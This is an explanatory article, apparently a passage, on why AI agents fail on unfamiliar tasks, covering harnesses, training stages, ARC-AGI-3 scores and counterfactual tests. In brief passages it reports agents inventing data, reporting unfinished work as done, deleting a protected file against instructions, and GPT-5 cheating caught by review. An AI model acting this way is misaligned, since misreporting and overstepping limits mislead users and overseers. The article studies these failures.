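# How AI agents fail on unfamiliar tasks, and why

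## What an AI agent is, and what makes a task unfamiliar to it

An AI agent is software that works towards a goal over many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Most agents today are LLM agents, which are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use them to write and repair software, search the web, analyse data and, increasingly, run experiments. Their performance is uneven. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release of February 2026, calls it "jagged" because the leading AI systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025, yet systems still failed at some tasks that look simple.

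Familiarity probably explains a good deal of this. A model's training may include thousands of worked examples resembling a task that takes an expert a week, but nothing resembling a task that any person would find easy. But "unfamiliar" can mean several things, and an agent can also fail on an unfamiliar task for reasons unrelated to its unfamiliarity. Distinguishing these meanings and causes takes some knowledge of how an agent works and what its training rewards.

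### The agent loop

A language model needs surrounding software, called a harness, to act as an agent. The harness supplies memory and tools and carries out the actions. *Phronix* (2026) explains that the model itself is stateless, so it keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the caller puts back into its input.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes a short run of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a software project to its readers. The harness builds the model's input from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request. The model returns a thought (a few lines of reasoning about adding the diagram) and a tool call, the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The model cannot run the command itself,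 so the harness runs it, adds the printed text to the input, and calls the model again. The input now contains the request, the thought, the command and the result. The model returns the next step, and the loop continues. The full record of such a run, with each thought, action and observation in order, is called its trajectory.

The run ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool call. In Bolin's example, the message is "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture." The user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed.

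Nothing in the basic loop tests whether the diagram is any good. The model that did the work also writes the closing message, which ends the run whether or not it is true. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness with the same stopping rule. Developers have to add any checks, and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists automatic verification among the things a harness may contain.

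Every trip round the loop makes the input longer, but a model can take into account only so much text in one call. Developers measure this limit, called the context window, in tokens (words or fragments of words), and it covers the model's output as well as its input. Hundreds of tool calls can fill the window. Before that happens, the harness usually replaces the long history with a shorter stand-in, often a summary, so that the run can continue. This is called compaction, and the model no longer has whatever the stand-in omits. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study that collected more than 3,100 trajectories from agents running on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, gives the example of an agent managing file permissions that lost the early notices about who owned which files because those messages had dropped out of the window.

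Some harnesses come with a rich set of file and web-search tools, according to *SkVM* (2026), while others provide only reading, writing and a command line; only some can start further agents to work in parallel. (Harnesses are also called "scaffolds". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some authors reserve that word for what exists before the run starts, though the two are hard to separate in practice.) Because the same model in a different harness is, for most practical purposes, a different agent, a test score belongs to the model and harness together.

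### What each stage of training rewards

Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own measure of success. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict human-made text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that pretraining maximises, for a text of $T$ tokens, as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

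where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The model does better the more probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This teaches it an enormous amount about the world, since knowing things helps with prediction. Strictly, though, what earns the score is a likely continuation, and a likely continuation need not be a true one.

The next stage is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes it as applying the same likelihood measure to a much smaller, hand-picked set of demonstrations, such as instructions paired with good responses. The score now rises with resemblance to the demonstration. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says this stage teaches "answers in the right shape".

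The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces its own outputs, each output $x$ receives a reward $R(x)$, and training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely in order to maximise the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[R(x)]$. What the model learns therefore depends on where the reward comes from. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) distinguishes between rewards from a second model, which has learned from human judgements which of two answers people prefer, and rewards from a fixed rule that compares the output with a reference answer.

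A judge of preferences can be "flattered and fooled", as *What Broke & Why* puts it, so training with one shapes a model's taste better than its correctness, and developers often skip it when they train models for agent work. A fixed rule is much harder to fool, but it exists only where somebody can write one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits RL with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the solution, and adds that RL is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Some recent progress has come from sources other than training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant gains to techniques that let a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers.

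One habit shows how the stages of training can affect an agent's behavior. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a study in which users left out information that a tool required. The models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for the real one. The proposed explanation is that pretraining teaches models to predict the next token, which rewards plausible values. That may well be where the habit comes from, but it may not be permanent, since later training could reward asking.

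### Four senses of "unfamiliar"

A task is unfamiliar to an agent when the model's training poorly covers the task's content, rules, required procedure or standard of success. It can be unfamiliar in some of these respects but not others, and each kind of unfamiliarity causes different problems.

The simplest case is content that was absent from training. For example, the names of the tables and columns in a company's private database may not appear in any public text. A model can still work with such a database if it looks the names up, but it may not do so. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that assumed every table had a column called `created_at`, a very common name, and kept inventing similar column names in its queries.

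In other tasks every element is well known and only a rule has changed. In the same study, an agent controlling a robot arm was told to put a block in the *mismatching* bowl, but it put a red block in a red bowl. The agent had no trouble grasping the block, but it followed the usual version of the exercise, which asks for a match. Its familiarity with that version misled it, and an agent that had never seen the matching task would have had less to mislead it.

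A task may also have no known procedure. The games of ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. Wang and colleagues explain how they count steps with a more familiar task, buying wireless headphones online for under $200. This takes at least eight actions, from searching and filtering by price to checking out, but many web pages describe how to do it.

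Finally, a task may have no clear or checkable standard of success. Asked to "show churned users" (customers who have left), one agent in the study by Wang and colleagues counted everybody who had not logged in for 30 days. The organisation had its own definition, which the request did not mention but the agent could have learned by asking. For some work, nobody can write the standard down in advance. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, asked models to design new tests for AI systems and had its own researchers score the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of them useful, though newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

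Outsiders can rarely verify whether a task is unfamiliar to a given model. The companies behind the leading models do not publish their training data, and they guard their RL tasks, if anything, more closely than the text. Even if the data were public, it would be unclear whether a forum thread about a similar puzzle, or a translation of it, makes a task familiar. Test scores can also overstate a model's ability on unfamiliar tasks. Albayaydh and colleagues cite evidence that test questions have entered training data and that some tests leak their own solutions. Testers can write new tasks and keep them private, which is good evidence that the model has not seen those exact tasks but much weaker evidence that it has seen nothing similar. A failure proves little about the training data, because models also fail at things they must have seen many times.

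### Four reasons a run can fail

It is hard to establish that a run failed because the model cannot do the task, even though that is the most obvious explanation. Albayaydh and colleagues describe successive results on TravelPlanner, a 2024 test in which an agent has to plan a trip of several days under many constraints. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models raised the figure to about 10%, and reasoning models with separate software to verify and criticise their plans reached about 65% in the best configuration. Changing the system around the model therefore overcame much of what had looked like a limit of the model itself.

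A model may also be able to do a task, but not every time. Its output is partly random, so two runs from the same starting point can go differently. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 essay by a member of METR's staff, reports on 19 METR software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Long tasks make this worse. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ and cannot recover from a mistake, it gets through $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. Real agents do sometimes recover, so this calculation is too simple, but it shows how a very capable model can still fail often on long tasks.

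A third possibility is that the harness may deprive the model of a tool, permission, or file it needs, or of an instruction that compaction has removed. This happened to the agent that lost the notices about file ownership. Wang and colleagues compare that case with one in which an agent was told not to modify sensitive system files and later ran a script that deleted one. The instruction was still in the context window, but the model did not act on it. The two cases look much the same to the owner of the files, but fixing the first requires a better harness, while fixing the second requires a better model.

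Lastly, the agent may do only part of the work and report all of it as done, or make up information it could not find. In the same study, an agent that had to retrieve a product detail missing from the website supplied a believable one. Ryan Greenblatt uses the term "apparent-success-seeking" for the general tendency to put making work look successful ahead of making it succeed.

Suppose the bike shed missing from the earlier diagram is a real component of the software. The agent may have left it out because the model cannot work out how it connects to the rest. The model might instead include it in eight runs out of ten, and this was one of the other two. The only file that describes the component may be in a folder that the harness does not let the agent read. Or the model may have read the README, skipped the code, drawn something typical and said it was done. In all four cases the user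 gets the same incomplete diagram with the same cheerful message.

Rerunning a failed task can rule out only some explanations. If the model succeeds 80% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in ten million, so ten failures rule that explanation out. They do not rule out a model that succeeds 10% of the time, which would fail ten times in a row about one time in three. They also do not rule out the unreadable folder, which stays unreadable on every attempt, or a settled habit of skipping the code. Checking for those requires opening the trajectory to see which files the agent tried to read, or changing the harness to see whether the result changes. The trajectory can also reveal problems when the outcome looks good. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases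 of cheating.

### What agents can do now

These failures occur in systems that do a great deal of expert work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is further evidence of this ability. METR's researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The horizon is usually the task length at which that chance is one half, so an agent still fails about half the time on tasks that long. The horizon has grown exponentially, and METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model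 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that growth was continuing.

Performance on a company's own work is patchier. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from a second OpenAI publication, released in November. Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running a finished model). They failed more than half of the research tasks even though they can do some jobs that take several days. These results are consistent with the September claim, which was about well-defined tasks and what the system *can* do. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set,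 and people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

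## Games without instructions

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a real task is new to a model. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, tried to solve this by inventing tasks. In March 2026 it launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 hand-made video games with no stated rules or goal. The best language models scored below 1% at launch, and by November one had scored 100%. ARC Prize and OpenAI explain the early models' low scores differently.

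### The games and the score

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. In its prompt, the model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to reply. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial.

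The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), describes how the designers tried to keep the games new. They ruled out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and relied on notions nearly everybody has, such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They also compared the games with one another, and considered two too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions. They designed the levels after the tutorial so that random play would win a level at most once in 10,000 attempts. Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 others, which it calls semi-private, and keeps the remaining 55 for a competition.

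How easy the games are for people depends on the measure. For ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public played in a San Francisco test centre, also without instructions and with one attempt at each game. ARC Prize describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans, but this means only that each game was finished by at least two people. Across the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the public game r11l finished it, while two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

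The score rewards players for finishing levels in few actions. For each level, the human baseline $h_l$ is the number of actions that the median player took, counting only the players who completed it. If the agent takes $a_l$ actions, its score for the level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, the score for the game is

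$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

and the overall result is the average over all games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the model can think for as long as it likes between them.

Suppose an agent completes three levels of a five-level game. On level 1 it takes 8 actions against a baseline of 10, and since $(10/8)^2$ is 1.56, the cap reduces its score to 1.15. It matches the baseline on level 2 and scores 1. On level 3 it takes 60 actions against a baseline of 30 and scores 0.25. The weighted sum is 1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 3.9, and dividing by 15 (the sum of the weights 1 to 5) gives 26%. If it had also matched the baseline on level 3, it would have scored 40%, the most an agent can earn from the first three levels.

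Because of the squaring, an agent that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the baseline gets only 25%. But a score below 1% means that the agent finished hardly anything. In a six-level game, completing the first level at the human pace is worth 1/21 of the total, or just under 5%. An agent that did this in one game out of ten, and did nothing else, would score about 0.5%, about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the best model tested at launch.

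### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 of the two models' replays and reasoning traces for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. They wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the model's reasoning step by step, and checked the findings by hand.

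Most often, the models noticed what an action did but never worked out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern in the corner of the screen. Opus had found by step 4 that one key rotated the container, and by step 6 that another poured or dipped the paint, but it never combined the two actions and scored zero. In another game, cn04, it correctly worked out by step 23 that it could rotate a shape and then place it. It then wrongly tried to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was mistaking changes along the top row of the screen for progress.

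Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew. Their reasoning mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and many others. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about combinations of keys, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. It took cd82 for a simulation of falling sand, or for Flood-It, a puzzle about filling a board with one colour. A person might also start with an analogy, but the models turned a slight visual resemblance into a full theory of the game, then used their actions to test things that mattered only if the theory was true. The robot arm that put a red block in a red bowl was following the usual version of a real exercise, whereas ARC-AGI-3 games have no usual version and the models made one up. Changing one rule of a familiar task is a more direct way to test for this habit.

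Some runs went wrong after an apparent success. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, a mistake that didn't prevent it from finishing the level. The game has seven levels, and the first is worth 1/28 of the total, so the 2.04% that Opus earned implies a human baseline of about 28 actions. Judged by the score alone, it had played the level fairly well. Level 2 required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them until the run ended. In ar25, by contrast, it correctly understood that objects in the first level moved as mirror images of each other. At step 227, on level 2, it even discovered the new element, that the player could move the mirror's axis, but it then began inventing rules about punching holes. Early mistakes also persist in longer, more ordinary agent runs.

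ARC Prize describes the two models as differing in compression, meaning how each reduced its observations to a theory of the game. Opus settled on a theory quickly and acted on it confidently, even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but less likely to build a plan on it. In ar25 it named the mirror effect, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In ka59 it correctly identified two target outlines and a second character that the player could switch to, but made no use of this.

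This contrast is suggestive, but it rests on only two models, which ARC Prize observed under different conditions. GPT-5.5 does not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize used a separate run in which the model was encouraged to describe how it interpreted the game and what it might try next. This set-up may well have led it to produce more interpretations.

### Exploration in simpler settings

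Opus stopped looking for alternatives too early, and GPT-5.5 did not stop. Both misjudged what decision theorists call the trade-off between exploration (trying something new to learn) and exploitation (using what one already knows). Researchers have studied this trade-off in language models using tasks much simpler than a video game, where they can calculate what the model should have done.

The simplest of these tasks is the bandit problem. A player chooses repeatedly among several options, each of which pays out at random around an average that the player does not know. One standard solution, the upper confidence bound or UCB, is to choose the option $a$ with the highest value of

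$$\bar{r}_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is the option's average payout so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the player has tried it, $t$ is the number of choices so far and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for options with few trials, so the player keeps going back to check them.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied and colleagues (2025) tested whether Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, could follow this method. Its written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 58% of those cases it then took the greedy action, the best of the options it had already tried, instead of the one its reasoning supported. The researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. Opus similarly failed to act on the relevant facts it had in cd82, but in the bandit problem Gemma2 had also written out the right procedure.

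Training can narrow the gap. Schmied and colleagues trained two smaller versions of Gemma2 with RL, basing the reward on the results of the actions the models chose after reasoning. Both versions then scored closer to the best possible play. They also became less likely to repeat whichever action appeared most often in their context, though this tendency did not disappear.

*Failing to Explore* (2026) found similar behaviour in tasks that limit the number of queries. In one, the model has to find the highest point of a hidden landscape by asking for the height at one place after another. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, tended to find a local peak early and spend most of its remaining queries nearby. Simple scripted strategies beat the models on every task at every query limit. A simple method also won a preview competition for ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025. The winning entry, a small neural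 network, learned to predict which actions would change the screen and tried those. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, according to *ARC-AGI-3*.

Gemma2 27B and Qwen2.5-7B are far weaker than the models that people now use as agents, so their habits may not persist in newer models. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) divides the reward that a model misses into the part it could not have earned because it never discovered where the reward was, and the part it failed to collect despite having discovered it. More capable models tended to do better on discovery, which is one reason to expect improvement.

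Newer work shows that the problem persists, and that models can retest too much or too little. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a simulated laboratory with a fixed budget of tests. The readings were noisy, so a high one could mean a good candidate or a lucky draw. Three of the models spent most of their budget retesting the same candidates. Another trusted single readings too much on one of the landscapes, where all five made a worse final choice than a basic script. When the researchers supplied a list of untried candidates, the models that had been repeating tests did so less, and two of them chose much better on real protein data. Part of their difficulty was therefore in thinking of alternatives, and a fairly simple addition to the harness could reduce it.

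### What the harness discarded

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) proposes another explanation for its models' low scores. It traces much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion to the official harness. The new model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, but it scored 7.8% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3.

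The model could still see its earlier moves and the brief notes that went with them, but the harness discarded its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also kept only the latest 175,000 characters of history. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 frames. If the same limit applied in the spring, Opus 4.7 could no longer see how it had played the first level when it found the movable axis at step 227 of ar25.

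OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead of deleting old messages. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as many output tokens, since it no longer had to reinterpret the game before each move. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Compaction can also do harm, as it did to the agent that lost the notices about file ownership, but here the alternative was to lose old messages altogether. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so it is unclear which mattered more.

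Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers it fair to use general settings that are available to every customer, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less even, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

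ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing context, including retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

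ARC Prize released the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by then GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100% with the adapter. With the Standard harness it scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The table lists the official scores, with a dash where no separate figure is available. The adapter figure for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not label the harness, but its scores for the other models match their adapter scores.

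| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | spring | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | spring | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

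Some recent models cannot do this. In the autumn, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that Anthropic released in October, scored 2.8%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.1%.

### Agents that write programs

Better memory is one way to help an agent with an unknown game. Another is to let the agent write and run code, and several research teams have built harnesses that allow this. The agent can then write its theory of the game as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happens on the screen, and search for a winning sequence of moves before making any.

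ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in one such harness, PRO-LONG. The game tu93 is a maze with guards and patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It added a second for combat when it met the guards, a third for the patrols' movements, and a fourth to check its predictions against what it saw. Opus 4.7 had failed to do this in cd82. As ARC Prize points out, the human testers had no such tools, so a PRO-LONG score reflects the model and its tools together. *Schema* (2026) describes another harness built on program induction, which means inferring a program that accounts for the observations, and tests it on all 25 public games.

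Astra could also write down precise rules without running any code. With the Standard harness, it developed a shorthand for its notes. In the game s5i5, it listed which point on the screen controlled each operation and the exact order for lengthening and shortening the coloured mechanisms. With a note like this, the model can still use what it learned about a button fifty moves later.

Much smaller models have done well with similar methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that ran an open model on a single graphics processor, with no internet access. The agent tested its hypotheses in short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which remained available when its context window filled up. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to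 a combination of many design and training choices. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56% on the private games, according to Faisal. ARC Prize reports that an earlier Tufa Labs entry, which won a prize at the end of June, was also a small open model that played by writing and running Python.

The mistakes such systems still make seem to come more from misunderstanding a game than from playing it badly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent called SARBLOH that cleared 143 of the 183 public levels in one run. It typically needed 77% as many actions as the human baseline on the levels it cleared. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. It now describes a more binary pattern, in which a model that understands how a game works usually plays it about as efficiently as a person, or better.

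### Model or harness?

The official scores make it possible to roughly separate the effects of the models and the harness. OpenAI's models went from 0.43% to 62.7% between the spring and September with the Standard harness, which never preserved their private reasoning, so that gain must have come from the models. Changing the harness raised the score from 62.7% to 99.9%, and it made an even larger difference at lower reasoning settings. With reasoning effort set to low, Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two effects.

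There is less evidence about the earliest failures, because OpenAI published its comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol. If better memory had also tripled GPT-5.5's score, the result would still have been only about 1.3%. But better memory might not multiply every model's score by the same amount. A model that loses its train of thought every turn may finish no levels, and might finish several once it can remember what it was doing. Losing access to its earlier reasoning could also explain why GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing. The inability to commit to a theory that was attributed to GPT-5.5 may therefore have been partly caused by the harness.

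*ARC-AGI-3* contains the most striking evidence that harnesses mattered early on. In a variant of the public game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, which let the model run code to search its own history. In bp35, it scored zero with or without the harness. The harness's designers had worked with only a few of the public games, and ARC Prize concludes from these results that specially engineered harnesses do not carry over to new games and are a poor way to measure progress towards general intelligence. That may be right, but the tr87 result also shows that a model with an official score of 0.5% could solve some of these games almost as efficiently as a person, given a better way to use what it had already seen.

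ARC Prize still holds that a generally intelligent system should be able to win with the Standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. OpenAI holds that a test should use the settings people use with the model. OpenAI's approach is more useful for deciding whether to give an agent unfamiliar work, provided the agent will run with those settings. A company that builds its own harness and drops the model's reasoning between calls may get a result closer to the Standard score.

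The games may also have become more familiar to models. The 55 semi-private games are still secret, but the format has been public since the preview competition of July 2025, so a developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which used static puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's code for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned.

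Claude Opus 5, which reached 30.2% in July, provides a partial test of this idea. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes its results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle made of common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on games of the same genre, though the Witness results cannot show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that the results do not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning, since a puzzle made of familiar mechanics may not test novelty.

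## Familiar tasks with one rule or tool changed

A low score on an unfamiliar game is hard to interpret because the game may also be more difficult than the familiar one. A more controlled method is to take a task that a model does well and change only one convention. If the new version is about as difficult, a lower score suggests that the model was relying on the usual version. These experiments are the most direct evidence that how often something appears in training affects how well a model handles it. Researchers have since extended the method to agents by changing a tool instead of a rule.

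### Arithmetic in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) calls such variants counterfactual tasks. One of them is addition in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35 in base 10, one adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, writes 2, carries 1 and gets 62. In base 9, twelve is one nine with three left over, so one writes 3, carries 1 and gets 63. The procedure is the same and the numbers have no more digits, but a model's training data will contain far more sums in base 10.

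A model might also get the sum wrong because it misunderstood the instruction, so the researchers added a comprehension check, a simpler question about the changed convention. For base 9, the question could be which number comes after 18 (the answer is 20).

*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes a comparison of models, including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, on the usual and changed versions of 11 tasks. The models did substantially worse on the changed versions. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension check, so misunderstanding explains little of its drop in performance. In most cases the models still beat chance, which they could not have done if they had only memorised answers to the usual version.

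### A shift cipher by hand

McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word should do better when the task, the input and the correct answer are all common in text, even if the task seems to have nothing to do with prediction. One of their tests was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses the example of FDW with a shift of 3. Moving each letter back three places gives CAT.

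Some shifts are much more common than others. People on internet forums have long hidden spoilers and the answers to jokes by shifting each letter 13 places, a method known as rot-13. It is convenient because the alphabet has 26 letters, so the same shift both encodes and decodes. A shift of 12 has no such use. CAT becomes PNG with a shift of 13 and OMF with a shift of 12. To decode OMF, one counts back 12 places from each letter, continuing from A to Z where necessary. Decoding PNG by counting works the same way but takes one more step per letter, so a model that does better with 13 than with 12 must be using something besides counting.

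The answer can also be common or rare. With a shift of 3, FDX decodes to CAU, which takes as much counting as decoding FDW to CAT. A model biased towards likely text may write CAT or CAR instead of CAU.

This inclination survived the first models that developers trained specifically to reason. McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested OpenAI's o1 on shift ciphers and three other ways of manipulating text, including Pig Latin. It did much better than earlier models on many of the tests. But all six models in the comparison, o1 included, were more accurate when the correct answer was probable text. The researchers' explanation is that o1's training probably still included next-word prediction. (Human raters may reinforce the same inclination through typicality bias, their preference for familiar-sounding text.)

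McCoy and colleagues intended their results partly as criticism, but they also find it remarkable that a language model, viewed as a system for predicting words, can decode rot-13 at all.

### Programming in rare languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) applied the idea to programming, at which models now excel. They wrote 80 problems and asked five models to solve them in "esoteric" languages, which have almost no practical use. A Brainfuck program is written with eight single-character commands that move along a tape of cells and change the numbers in them. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. A Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play. In May 2026, GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, had 684,596 projects tagged as Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare.

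The problems ranged from adding two integers to implementing classical algorithms. Each model received the language's documentation, and its program had to produce exactly the right output in all six test cases. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. The best result in an esoteric language was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, whose programs are laid out on a two-dimensional grid. The model reached that score only when it could see the errors from each attempt and revise its program up to five times. In the esoteric languages, no model solved any problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

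Rarity explains only part of this large gap. All five languages can in principle express any program that Python can, but not necessarily easily. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages are awkward by design. A programmer who knew Python and Brainfuck equally well would still take far longer to count prime numbers in Brainfuck.

The scores also do not follow rarity very closely. Whitespace has more GitHub projects (125) than Befunge-98 (86) or Shakespeare (11), yet no model solved any Whitespace problems, while some models solved a few in each of the other two. GPT-5.4 often wrote valid Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs that did the wrong thing, but in the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts failed before they could run. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, so its scores are a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

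### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) made much smaller changes and tested models from as recently as November. Its 544 questions are meant to be easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the names, order or layout but are supposed to test the same skill at the same difficulty.

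Each model answered every question six times, without tools. If it was right $c$ times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

$$\text{pass}^4 = \binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

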